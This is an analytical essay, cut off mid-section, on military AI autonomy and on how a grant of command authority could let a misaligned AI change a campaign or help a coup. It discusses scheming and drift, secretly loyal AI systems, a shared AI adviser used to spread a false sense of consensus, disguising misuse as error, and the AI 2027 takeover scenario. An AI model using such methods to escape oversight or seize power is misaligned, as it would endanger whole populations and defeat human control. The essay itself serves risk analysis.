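# Autonomy in weapons and autonomy in command: which military authority would give an AI power

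## What a weapon decides and what a commander decides

Military autonomy means delegating military tasks to machines that carry them out without a person directing each step. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no input from its operator during the engagement. More recently, militaries have also begun using AI in headquarters. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

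Militaries can delegate decisions to machines at different levels. With weapon-level autonomy, a single weapon finds, follows or attacks a target without further human input, within limits that people set before launch. With mission-level autonomy, software divides an assigned task among several drones or vehicles and changes the division as events unfold. With command-level autonomy, an AI decides on objectives, plans, priorities or the allocation of forces, either formally or in practice.

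The difference between a weapon's decisions and a commander's matters for AI safety because it affects how much a misaligned AI could do with military authority. A misaligned AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and would reject if they saw them. A faulty weapon can kill the people near it. Whether an AI could change the course of a campaign, or who holds armed power, depends on which decisions people have handed to it, and even one ordinary attack involves many decisions.

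### One attack, from political aim to explosion

Suppose that an invader has occupied a province of a NATO member. The allied governments decide the aim of the war, which might be to drive the invader out without striking anything inside its own borders. This political decision directly affects the choice of targets. Drawing on NATO doctrine, Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, defines which sets of targets military staffs may consider.

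The commander turns the political aim into a military objective, in this case to cut off supplies to the enemy troops west of a river. The staff then draw up candidate plans, called courses of action. One is to destroy the bridges and depots from the air, and another is to seize the crossings on the ground. The commander picks the air campaign. Somebody must then allocate forces to it, and every aircraft sent to the bridges leaves one fewer to defend the capital.

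Staff choose targets only at this stage, and each choice involves many decisions. In Sari's account of NATO's deliberate targeting cycle, staff first locate and describe a candidate, such as a road bridge, and assess its significance. If it meets the standard, they put it on a Candidate Target List. Reviewers check the intelligence behind it, then ask whether the bridge is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. It may then go on the Joint Target List, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff rank the remaining targets by the commander's objectives, and approved targets go on a prioritised list for the units that will attack them.

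Planners must also choose a weapon, a step that doctrine calls weaponeering, and weigh the expected harm to civilians. A heavy missile might bring down a span that a dozen small drones would only damage. They then pick the aim point, the exact spot the weapon should hit, such as a pier rather than the middle of the deck. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the bridge on the list. After launch, the missile's seeker corrects its course over the last few metres, and the missile explodes.

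When a supply convoy turns up without warning, crews apply the same kinds of criteria in less time. They follow the doctrinal sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. This is one version of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Before the chain starts, people have already decided the objective, the plan and the allocation of forces, which determine what the crews look for and what weapons they have.

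The decisions in this attack differ greatly in their consequences. Choosing a different pier would have changed only where the bridge was damaged. A different target list would have changed weeks of bombing. A different ground plan would have endangered other units and might have changed how the campaign ended.

### Command and control

Command and control, or C2, is the armed forces' term for the exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, systems and procedures that support it. Usage varies. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) adopt the Pentagon's definition, in which a "properly designated commander" directs forces to accomplish a mission. They also cite the historian Martin van Creveld, who used "command" for all of this, much as people use "management" for the running of a company.

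In *Understanding Command and Control*, a book from a Pentagon research programme, Alberts and Hayes (2006) object to the official wording on the grounds that checking whether a designated commander exists doesn't show how well command is being carried out. They prefer to list the functions of command, such as establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules, monitoring progress and providing resources, and to leave open who performs them. This is useful for thinking about AI because, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, an analyst can then describe a change in who performs a function without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

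In command and control (C2), command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control adjusts the execution to keep events within the bounds command has set. Alberts and Hayes illustrate this with a heated room, in which someone chooses the temperature and a thermostat maintains it. In an army, the chosen temperature corresponds to the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that guides subordinates when their orders no longer cover the situation.

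Giving a machine control can be dangerous even if people keep command. In an opinion column for The Cipher Brief, *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, Joey Gagnard writes that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while maintaining command, and he comes close to treating this as safe. His examples of such delegation range from surveying a defined area to identifying and destroying targets in one. Alberts and Hayes define control broadly. Once an operation has begun, they count changes to roles, responsibilities and the allocation of resources as control, and only a change of intent as command. They also let control interpret the intent, as far as command allows. A machine with control alone could therefore move air-defence batteries away from the capital, if its guidelines left room for the move.

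### Three ways of classifying military autonomy

Researchers and officials have classified autonomy in several ways, for different purposes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), written to help engineers decide what to automate, divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. An air-defence system might collect and sort radar tracks by itself but leave the decision to fire to an officer. This approach improves on asking whether a system "is autonomous", because one has to specify which functions are automated.

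However, the four functions do not capture what a decision is about. A drone that steers left and a planning system that sends three brigades north both "decide", possibly at the same level of automation. In human factors, the model's own field, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Richard and colleagues criticise military cycle models, such as the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, for following a single decision-maker and omitting the limits of each party's authority and the exchanges between levels of command. The same criticism seems to apply to the four-function model.

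The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by how they use force. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), on a March 2016 expert meeting, singles out the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its definition on these functions. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike. The US directive on autonomous weapons defines them in nearly the same way.

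By this definition, a landmine is an autonomous weapon even if it contains no AI. A drone that locks onto a tank its operator has already chosen is not, and neither is a decision-support system, which is software that informs, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. The definition is deliberately narrow, since the ICRC lists autonomous weapons as only one of three military uses of AI that particularly concern it. The definition suits a legal argument about whether a user can judge beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful.

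The definition is a poor guide to an AI's power, because it covers only the last part of the attack on the bridge. Sari argues that even target selection is never wholly the machine's work, because people choose the category of target and the weapon finds a member of it. A system that drew up the target list for an entire theatre of war would fall outside the definition if a person approved each strike.

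Alberts and Hayes classify ways of running a force, rather than machines, along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who is entitled to decide what), the patterns of interaction among people, and the distribution of information. Decision rights belong to whoever others accept as authoritative on a question, whether by law, practice or force of personality, so the actual allocation can differ from the one on paper. They regard the allocation of decision rights as the most fundamental dimension because it shapes who deals with whom, and these two dimensions together largely determine who knows what.

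This is the only one of the three schemes that can account for an AI in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without the organisation explicitly deciding that they should. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the common operational picture, the shared display of friendly, enemy and civilian activity, for a group of warships, and chooses which sensors to query. That choice determines what information the commander has to reason with, even if no regulation gives the agent a decision right.

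The scheme measures how widely an organisation spreads decision rights, but not how much each right matters. Its scale runs from one actor holding all the rights to everybody holding an equal share, and the right to pick a pier counts the same as the right to pick the objective of a war. The scheme is also of little use for a single munition in its last seconds of flight, when there is hardly any organisation to describe.

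### Six systems and the human "loop"

Public debate mostly uses a simpler vocabulary. A person is "in the loop" when the machine must wait for their approval. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while they supervise and, in the ICRC's description, can intervene and deactivate it. A person is "out of the loop" when the machine acts without approval or supervision.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should specify which system they mean. The comparison below describes common arrangements for six typical systems, and a particular product may differ.

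| System | What it typically settles | Functions automated (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Selects and attacks targets (ICRC)? | Effect on command (Alberts and Hayes) | Person's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing drone | The last seconds of flight towards one target | Acquiring, analysing, acting | No, if an operator picked the target | Almost none | In the loop for the target, out of it for the final approach |
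| Drone group | Which drone does which part of a task | All four, within one mission | Yes, if it finds and strikes its own targets | Drones coordinate without a human dispatcher | On the loop |
| Fire-allocation tool | Which gun or drone should attack which target | Analysing, proposing a decision | No | Software does ranking that staff used to do | In the loop |
| Command network | What commanders see, and which options reach them | Acquiring, analysing | No | Changes who knows what across the force | In the loop |
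| Planning agent | Which courses of action a commander gets to compare | Analysing, proposing a decision | No | Frames the commander's choice | In the loop |
| Political adviser | How a leader understands the choice to fight, escalate or stop | Analysing, proposing a decision | No | Informal influence on whoever holds the highest decision rights | In the loop |

The systems involved in the largest decisions are the ones with a person most firmly in the loop. The label describes only a person's role in a single decision, whatever its size. A sailor who supervises a Phalanx gun is on the loop for the destruction of one missile. A general who approves an AI-written plan is in the loop, and that approval may commit tens of thousands of soldiers for a month. A rule requiring a person in the loop would therefore prohibit the gun's supervised mode but allow the AI-written plan.

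Opinion research has the same gap. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how automated they were. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The scenarios did not vary the scale of the decision. The paper does warn that having a person formally in the loop is not enough, and that the person must be able to understand the system, monitor it, intervene and answer for the outcome. That is a better standard, but someone could fully meet it for each strike and still have no say over the list the strikes came from.

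An attack has more than one loop. Habsora, a system that Israel has used to generate targets, reportedly compares telecommunications, imagery and location data before it alerts an analyst, for example to check that a suspicious telephone is at a particular address. The analyst is in the loop for that alert, but there may be nobody in the loop for the many comparisons that produce no alert, and the analyst never considers those. Sari notes that some automated processes leave the human decision substantively open, while others may reduce it to confirmation. Simonetti and Tripodi predict that the decision phase of warfare will continue to need a human "on the loop", but the significance of this prediction depends greatly on whether they mean the decision to hit the pier, to bomb the bridges or to fight for the province.

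## What makes a grant of military authority useful to a misaligned AI

Suppose an alliance fighting for an occupied province lets an AI decide which units go to the river crossings and which stay behind to guard the capital. Officers connect the AI to the system that sends movement orders, and units obey because the orders come through the proper channel. If the AI has an aim that nobody intended, it could pursue that aim by choosing among the deployments it is already allowed to order. It would not need to break into any system, and every order it sent would be valid.

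### Hidden or drifting aims

An AI might come to have such an aim in at least two ways, which *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) calls scheming and drift. A scheming AI covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned, so it would have reason to behave well until it had enough authority to advance them. Drift is a gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments. A drifting AI need not plan or conceal anything, but its operators may keep trusting it because of a good record that is now out of date.

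The evidence that AI systems do these things is contested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues track seven warning signs, including scheming and drift, and report that all seven have appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of 19 studies and called loss of control only "weakly plausible", a judgement about the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk. Many of the experiments were artificial, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real deployments. The two findings are compatible because the first group recorded whether the signs had appeared, while the second assessed how much the studies prove.

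Uuk and colleagues also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those now in use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites two security incidents from July 2026 as cases of lost control. The UK AI Security Institute reported one, and the other involved OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

Uuk and colleagues deliberately leave out passive loss of control, in which competition or trust leads people to delegate important decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. A grant of military authority could involve both passive and active loss of control, if people gradually hand over the authority and the AI then uses it against them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice such subtle declines in human control until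 they have already ceded their authority.

Two other dangers can look much like misalignment from outside. An intruder who hacks into a fleet of drones takes authority that nobody granted. Encryption and software patches may stop the intruder, but they don't stop an AI that already has the right credentials. If a general orders obedient machines to seize parliament, the machines are doing exactly what their operator wants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats people, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. The answer matters here because making an AI follow orders more reliably reduces the danger from misalignment but increases the danger from the general.

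### How a few battalions can take a country

Armed power depends on many people acting together, and most of them decide what to do by guessing what the others will do. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of all coups fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by matching what others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer therefore has to think more about which side will win than about which side deserves to win.

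In a hypothetical army of 100 battalions, ten back a coup and 90 prefer the government, but each of the 90 will resist only if it expects at least 40 others to do the same. If they all expect resistance, they resist and the coup fails, but if they all expect none, they stay in their barracks and the coup succeeds, even though all 90 still prefer the government. Both outcomes are stable, so the plotters have to convince the battalions that the others won't resist.

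Singh calls this "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, recounts some of the methods in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, from AXRP. Plotters capture a radio station and broadcast a believable claim of victory, or they gather the top commanders, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

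Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a country could be at risk even if only part of its military were automated, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the interview, Davidson suggests that 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal to the plotters would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

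Authority to keep forces where they are could be nearly as useful to a misaligned AI as authority to make them attack. An AI in charge of movement orders could leave the most loyal brigades stationed away from the capital. If it also controlled what their commanders saw, it could make the capital appear calm when it was not.

Applying this to AI requires caution. Singh studied human plotters, and the Australian Outlook review notes that coups by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often. An AI has no rank, and soldiers might not knowingly follow one, so it would probably have to act in a human commander's name. Coups are also rare in mature democracies, which Davidson and his co-authors attribute to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. Even after a coup, power can be hard to keep. Davidson mentions a military government in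 Ghana that handed power back because of widespread dissatisfaction, though he thinks a regime that could replace uncooperative people with machines might avoid this.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who misuse AI, but its account of the military also applies to misalignment. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others, such as the soldiers who drive their tanks. Soldiers' reluctance to follow unlawful or unethical orders has historically been an important check on power. Machines that fully replace soldiers remove this check, unless their designers deliberately build in something like it. Military competition gives governments a reason to deploy the machines anyway, perhaps in a hurry.

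The report describes four ways of using military AI in a coup. A head of state or commander could have the machines built to put their orders above the law. A developer could give the machines a secret loyalty. An attacker could hack them, or somebody could use AI to design and build a private force in secret. The first is most like granting authority to a misaligned AI, because it relies on a flaw in the command structure. Whoever heads that structure, whether a president or a planning system, commands forces that obey orders without hesitation.

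The report supports training military AI to refuse unlawful orders as a remedy, but warns that this will be difficult. Laws, orders and ethical norms can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is lawful. Commanders may also dislike weapons that question their orders. When the report was published, militaries designed their AI only to follow instructions and left human operators to judge whether those instructions were lawful. Misalignment adds a further difficulty, because if the AI that issues orders and the AI that checks them come from the same model, the checking AI may have the same flaw it is supposed to catch.

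Human soldiers are also an imperfect safeguard, because they can refuse only what they recognise as wrong. They might mutiny if ordered to fire on parliament, but they would not mutiny if ordered to drive to a depot 50 kilometres further north, even if the order's purpose was to leave the capital undefended.

A misaligned AI would probably find this scenario harder to carry out than a human plotter would. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does. A company that wanted to plant a secret loyalty could assign many capable AI systems to the task and train the model to pass each safety test. A misaligned AI would have to work out for itself what the tests were, how to pass them and when to act.

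### Six questions about a grant

Researchers who study loss of control have increasingly looked at what an AI is connected to, as well as what it can do. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, single out three features of a deployment: how important the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. These apply equally to a bank or a hospital. For military authority, the logic of coups and the problem of refusal suggest more specific questions:

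1. How many forces does the grant reach?
2. Does the AI choose ends, or only means?
3. How long does it act before the next human decision?
4. Must people carry out its output, and could they refuse?
5. Would misuse look different from error?
6. Do many copies act alike?

Reach should include every unit the AI can hold back or mislead, as well as those it can send into battle. A Phalanx gun reaches only what flies near one ship, while a system that allocates aircraft across a theatre of war reaches every aircraft it allocates, including those it leaves on the ground.

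Whether an AI chooses ends or means depends partly on whose perspective one takes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and arranges goals in a hierarchy where lower ones serve higher ones. In the attack on the bridge, cutting off the enemy's supplies was a means for the allied governments and an end for everyone who chose targets. We therefore need to ask how high in the hierarchy the AI sets goals. Even an AI that only chooses means can defeat the end it is supposed to serve, for example by choosing a plan that is bound to take effect too late.

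The time between human decisions matters because it limits what the AI can finish before the next one. A defensive gun can do its greatest harm within seconds, but only to what it can hit. An AI that moves brigades may need two days to put them somewhere they can't easily return from, so a daily review could catch the move halfway. Kempkey and colleagues add that when an AI acts without approval, signs of misalignment can go unnoticed, letting harmful behaviour persist.

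When people carry out orders an AI produced, their power to refuse depends on how many of those orders they can see. A pilot who sees one target and a truck driver who sees one route can't tell that the week's orders, taken together, have emptied the country's fuel depots. Human refusal is a stronger safeguard if somebody sees the whole pattern, has time to understand it, and has the standing to object.

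Failures in war often have innocent explanations. People will investigate if a missile hits the army's own headquarters, but if a brigade arrives a day late, they will probably blame the roads. Kempkey and colleagues describe three problems with catching a misaligned AI in a conflict zone. Observers may miss the behaviour because information is poor. If they notice it, they may be unable to attribute it to the AI. And even when they are sure of the cause, there may be nobody with the jurisdiction, access or security to shut the system down. Attribution seems especially hard for decisions made in a headquarters, since reasonable commanders often disagree about them.

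Copies matter because a conspiracy among people can fail if any one of them refuses. Suppose that a plot needs 20 officers and that each independently has an even chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do so is about one in a million. If 20 copies of one model replaced the officers and always decided alike, the chance would be one in two. (The same uniformity means that an ordinary software fault can affect a whole fleet.) *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which most military personnel consult the same AI adviser, and it tells all of them at once that a coup already has broad support. The adviser plays the same role as Singh's captured radio station, except that each listener hears the message as private advice.

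However, real copies would not always agree, because they would work from different information. Davidson also expects a future military to run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and doubts that anyone could easily bring all of it under one controller. Militaries already check what they buy for foreign sabotage, and these checks may also help against sabotage by an AI.

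The answers affect one another. A daily human review offers little protection if reviewers would mistake misuse for bad luck, and an AI with enormous reach may still be fairly safe if informed people must carry out each step. A homing drone in its last seconds of flight needs nobody's cooperation, but it can destroy only one target.

### How war could widen the grants

Governments can change how much authority they give an AI. Kempkey and colleagues examine whether wars other than those between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars, would lead to riskier grants. They suggest that wars make speed, scale and autonomy seem more valuable. Leaders under threat may then give an AI more "affordances", the paper's term for the information, permissions and connections that increase what an AI can do.

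In their account, military authority would help a misaligned AI in three ways. Access to military data and internal communications would help it understand its situation more accurately. The power to issue commands would let it pursue its goals more effectively, and freedom from human approval would let it continue for longer before anyone noticed. They think the case is strongest in fragile states during prolonged conflicts. Such a state loses administrators and officers who might have supervised an AI, and may replace them with AI.

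The paper calls loss of control the most speculative of its three hypotheses; the other two concern great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. It puts no numbers on loss of control, on the grounds that even rough estimates would give false precision, and it describes the part about affordances as plausible but dependent on context. The whole argument assumes that the countries or groups at war can get AI capable enough to be dangerous.

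They also offer several counterarguments. A government fighting for survival might prefer predictable weapons, because a failure in war can be disastrous. Safer AI might perform almost as well as less safe AI, in which case war would create no pressure to do without it. AI could even strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. And these wars might not add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI already creates. The last point seems the most serious for their comparison between types of war, but it does little to weaken the underlying worry, because the pressure from ordinary competition would remain. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that those who deploy AI may cut back on limits to its permissions and access when such limits are costly or slow to develop.

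*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a case of this kind involving great powers. An American company builds an AI that secretly pursues its own aims. In the ending where the company does not slow down, a successor to that AI advises the government and uses rivalry with China as its best argument for more authority. It proposes that officials give it an experimental army to develop tactics and factories to build better drones. The officials are cautious at first but widen its authority as it performs well. Both countries arm themselves with AI-designed weapons until the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty, which gives a single jointly designed AI a position of trust on both sides. In 2030 that AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

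In the scenario *AI 2027*, the military grant matters mainly because of what it leads to. Fear of China persuades officials to lift restrictions, which lets the AI gain factories and robots. The army itself does little of the killing. A scenario can show how such steps might fit together but not how likely they are, and few other works describe the military steps in comparable detail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to allow an estimate of its economic cost, and only one of those ended in large-scale war.

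### Whether a very capable AI would need a grant

An AI far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and weapons design might be able to take power without holding any military post. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes four military routes to a coup, and only one of them, secretly building a private force, does not require a state to have deployed military AI first. In the paper's example, a company automates all its work, earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones. A misaligned AI that ran the company could presumably do the same without the chief executive. If so, limits on military authority would restrain only AIs too weak to take power without it.

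A grant of military authority would still be useful to a misaligned AI because it lowers the capability the AI needs to gain power. An AI that already commands forces does not have to defeat their cyber defences, or build a rival army and hide the factories that supply it. Bengio and colleagues argue that even when an AI has worrying abilities and tendencies, the likelihood and severity of losing control depend heavily on where and how people deploy it. Chin and colleagues go further, arguing that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control to varying degrees. However, they define control broadly, and many of the losses they include are far less serious than losing control of an army.

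The private army also depends on grants of civilian authority, because somebody has to let the AI run the company, spend the money and operate the factories. The objection therefore seems to be a reason to limit other kinds of authority as well as military authority, not a reason to think limits are useless.

A weak AI, however, might gain little from a grant. To exploit command of a theatre of war, it would have to understand the political situation, plan over weeks and avoid suspicion. Grants should therefore matter most for AIs that are capable enough to use military authority but not yet able to gain power without it. Nobody knows how long AI development will stay in that range. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the possibility that once AI automates its own development, its skills in weapons design, strategy and hacking could all surpass those of human experts at about the same time. New restrictions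 might then come too late, and much would depend on the authority AI systems already held.

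## Terminal guidance and target engagement in a single weapon

Armies already give AI control, on a large scale, over the last few hundred metres of a small drone's flight. Engineers call this terminal guidance. It is common on first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that pilots steer using goggles that show the drone's camera view. Most FPV drones fly into their target and explode.

The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and looks for a target in the video. After finding and confirming one, such as a truck, the pilot flips a switch and the software takes over the flying. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in which one algorithm follows the target while another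 controls the flight. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels, which can slide off the truck as the drone gets closer. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that his module finds the vehicle's outline and aims for the middle.

The main purpose of terminal guidance is to defeat jamming. A jammer drowns out the radio link with noise, and an unguided drone then crashes or flies straight on. Portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, while RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the guidance module works over the last 400 to 500 metres. A pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammed zone, and the software completes the attack if the link fails. On some systems, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link still works.

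### Weapons that choose a target by type

Other weapons search an area and attack whatever fits a description. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles while it looks for a target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) regards such weapons as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly says that the Patriot air-defence system's software follows if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident. A trained model derives its rules from examples, and it may produce wrong outputs with high confidence when a scene differs from those examples.

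On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that reportedly used such a model killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people sent the drone to a gas station and left it to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way. His account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage of this drone and others. They found a small commercial computer but no antenna, so nobody could have called the drone off. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, another Russian drone that selects its own targets and has no link to an operator.

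Ukraine has run its own trials. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report on a test two years earlier that sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no deaths reported. Both countries still seem to be experimenting with these weapons, whereas lock-on guidance is already routine.

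This difference matters for power because a pilot must pick the target for each lock-on drone. Ten thousand drones therefore require ten thousand human choices, and any pilot can refuse. However, guidance makes pilots easier to replace, since learning to use it can take as little as half an hour. With weapons that search for their own targets, one person could choose an area and a type of target for the whole batch.

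### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most repeated claim about terminal guidance is that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The comparison appears to come from Bondar's report, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated it the day the report came out. Bondar supports the figures with confirmation from several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not with a counted trial, and some of those people presumably sold guidance systems.

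The higher figure also resembles an older forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could hit their targets about 80% of the time. *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Hunder, 2024) reports this prediction and his estimate for drones without guidance, which was 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots. Bondar's own report gives 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A baseline of 10–20% therefore overstates how much guidance would improve the hit rate of experienced pilots.

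The best count of unguided flights comes from a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, found that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Including missions the team declined because it knew they would fail lowers the rate to 20–30%. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the sorties.

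If guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, and all of them had gone on to hit and explode, the team's rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. Guidance might also have corrected some of the pilots' misses, but it would not have prevented flat batteries or the warhead failures that occurred in roughly 10% of sorties. A rate of 70–80% is therefore conceivable. A three- or fourfold improvement is much harder to believe for a competent team, because it would raise a 43% rate well above 100%.

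Results from guided drones in combat are sparse. The Fourth Law's module hit with all ten of its trial launches, and then with about half of the first 20 that the Nemesis brigade used in combat, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Twenty uses are too few for a precise estimate, since ten hits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Still, a gap between trials and combat is unsurprising, and it fits David Hambling's report in Forbes that developers claimed 80% while front-line commanders described mixed results, as summarized in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). The term "hit" is also loose, since Bondar's interviewees expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means somewhere on the tank rather than its weakest point.

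Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of guided and unguided FPV drones flown by similar crews against similar targets, and figures from 2026 mostly measure other things. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that guidance spread across short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range "middle-strike" drones in spring 2026, but gives no hit rate. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts hits since the start of the year, which can't be converted into a rate without the number of drones launched. Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) give a rate of 10–12%, but for long-range drones, which have to get past air defences deep inside Russia.

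### The limits on one weapon

A higher hit rate makes a drone more dangerous to its target but adds almost nothing to the drone's operational leverage, which is the ability to use delegated authority to change the course of a campaign or who holds armed power. The drone carries one warhead, flies for minutes, covers a small area, does not control its own launch and commands nobody. Its software is also too narrow to plan a coup. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets, for tasks such as recognising vehicles, so that the models run on cheap chips.

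None of these limits is absolute. An FPV drone's charge weighs at most about 1.5 kilograms, and most of Jajcay's missions were against targets another weapon had already hit. But a small weapon can have a large effect if it kills an important person. In a chapter on global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite the killing of Iran's top nuclear scientist in November 2020 with a remotely controlled machine gun, whose AI corrected for the delay in the operator's signal. People had chosen the victim and brought the gun within range, whereas a drone acting on its own would have to identify both the person and their importance.

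Some weapons stay active for longer than a few minutes. Jajcay mentions drones on fibre-optic cable that can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle, and a landmine can stay armed for years. A longer wait gives a weapon more chances to attack the wrong thing, but it still attacks only once.

The range of these weapons is also growing. The middle-strike drones that Axe describes hunt supply convoys across a zone about 150 miles deep, which contains many more valuable targets than the few kilometres around a trench. If such a drone searches for its own target and jamming has cut the link, nobody can recall it, but whoever programs the flight still decides which part of the zone the drone searches.

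The Fourth Law hopes to build sentry drones that would take off by themselves when they detect an enemy drone approaching a trench. The drones would have some control over their launch, but soldiers would choose where to place them and what kind of threat they respond to.

A weapon with no command authority can still provoke people who command forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed AI system patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. This is a more serious weakness in the argument, because two governments might go to war over the incident, and the size of the warhead would no longer limit the damage. But the patrol system could not control what happened next, since people on both sides would decide whether to escalate. Provoking them would therefore be a very unreliable way for a misaligned AI to bring about a particular outcome.

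### A fault shared by the whole fleet

The strongest objection is that drones that look separate may run the same software. Litnarovych reports for United24 Media that the manufacturer Vyriy now fits The Fourth Law's module as standard on one of the most widely used drones at the front. If that module had a fault or a deliberately hidden rule, every copy would have it.

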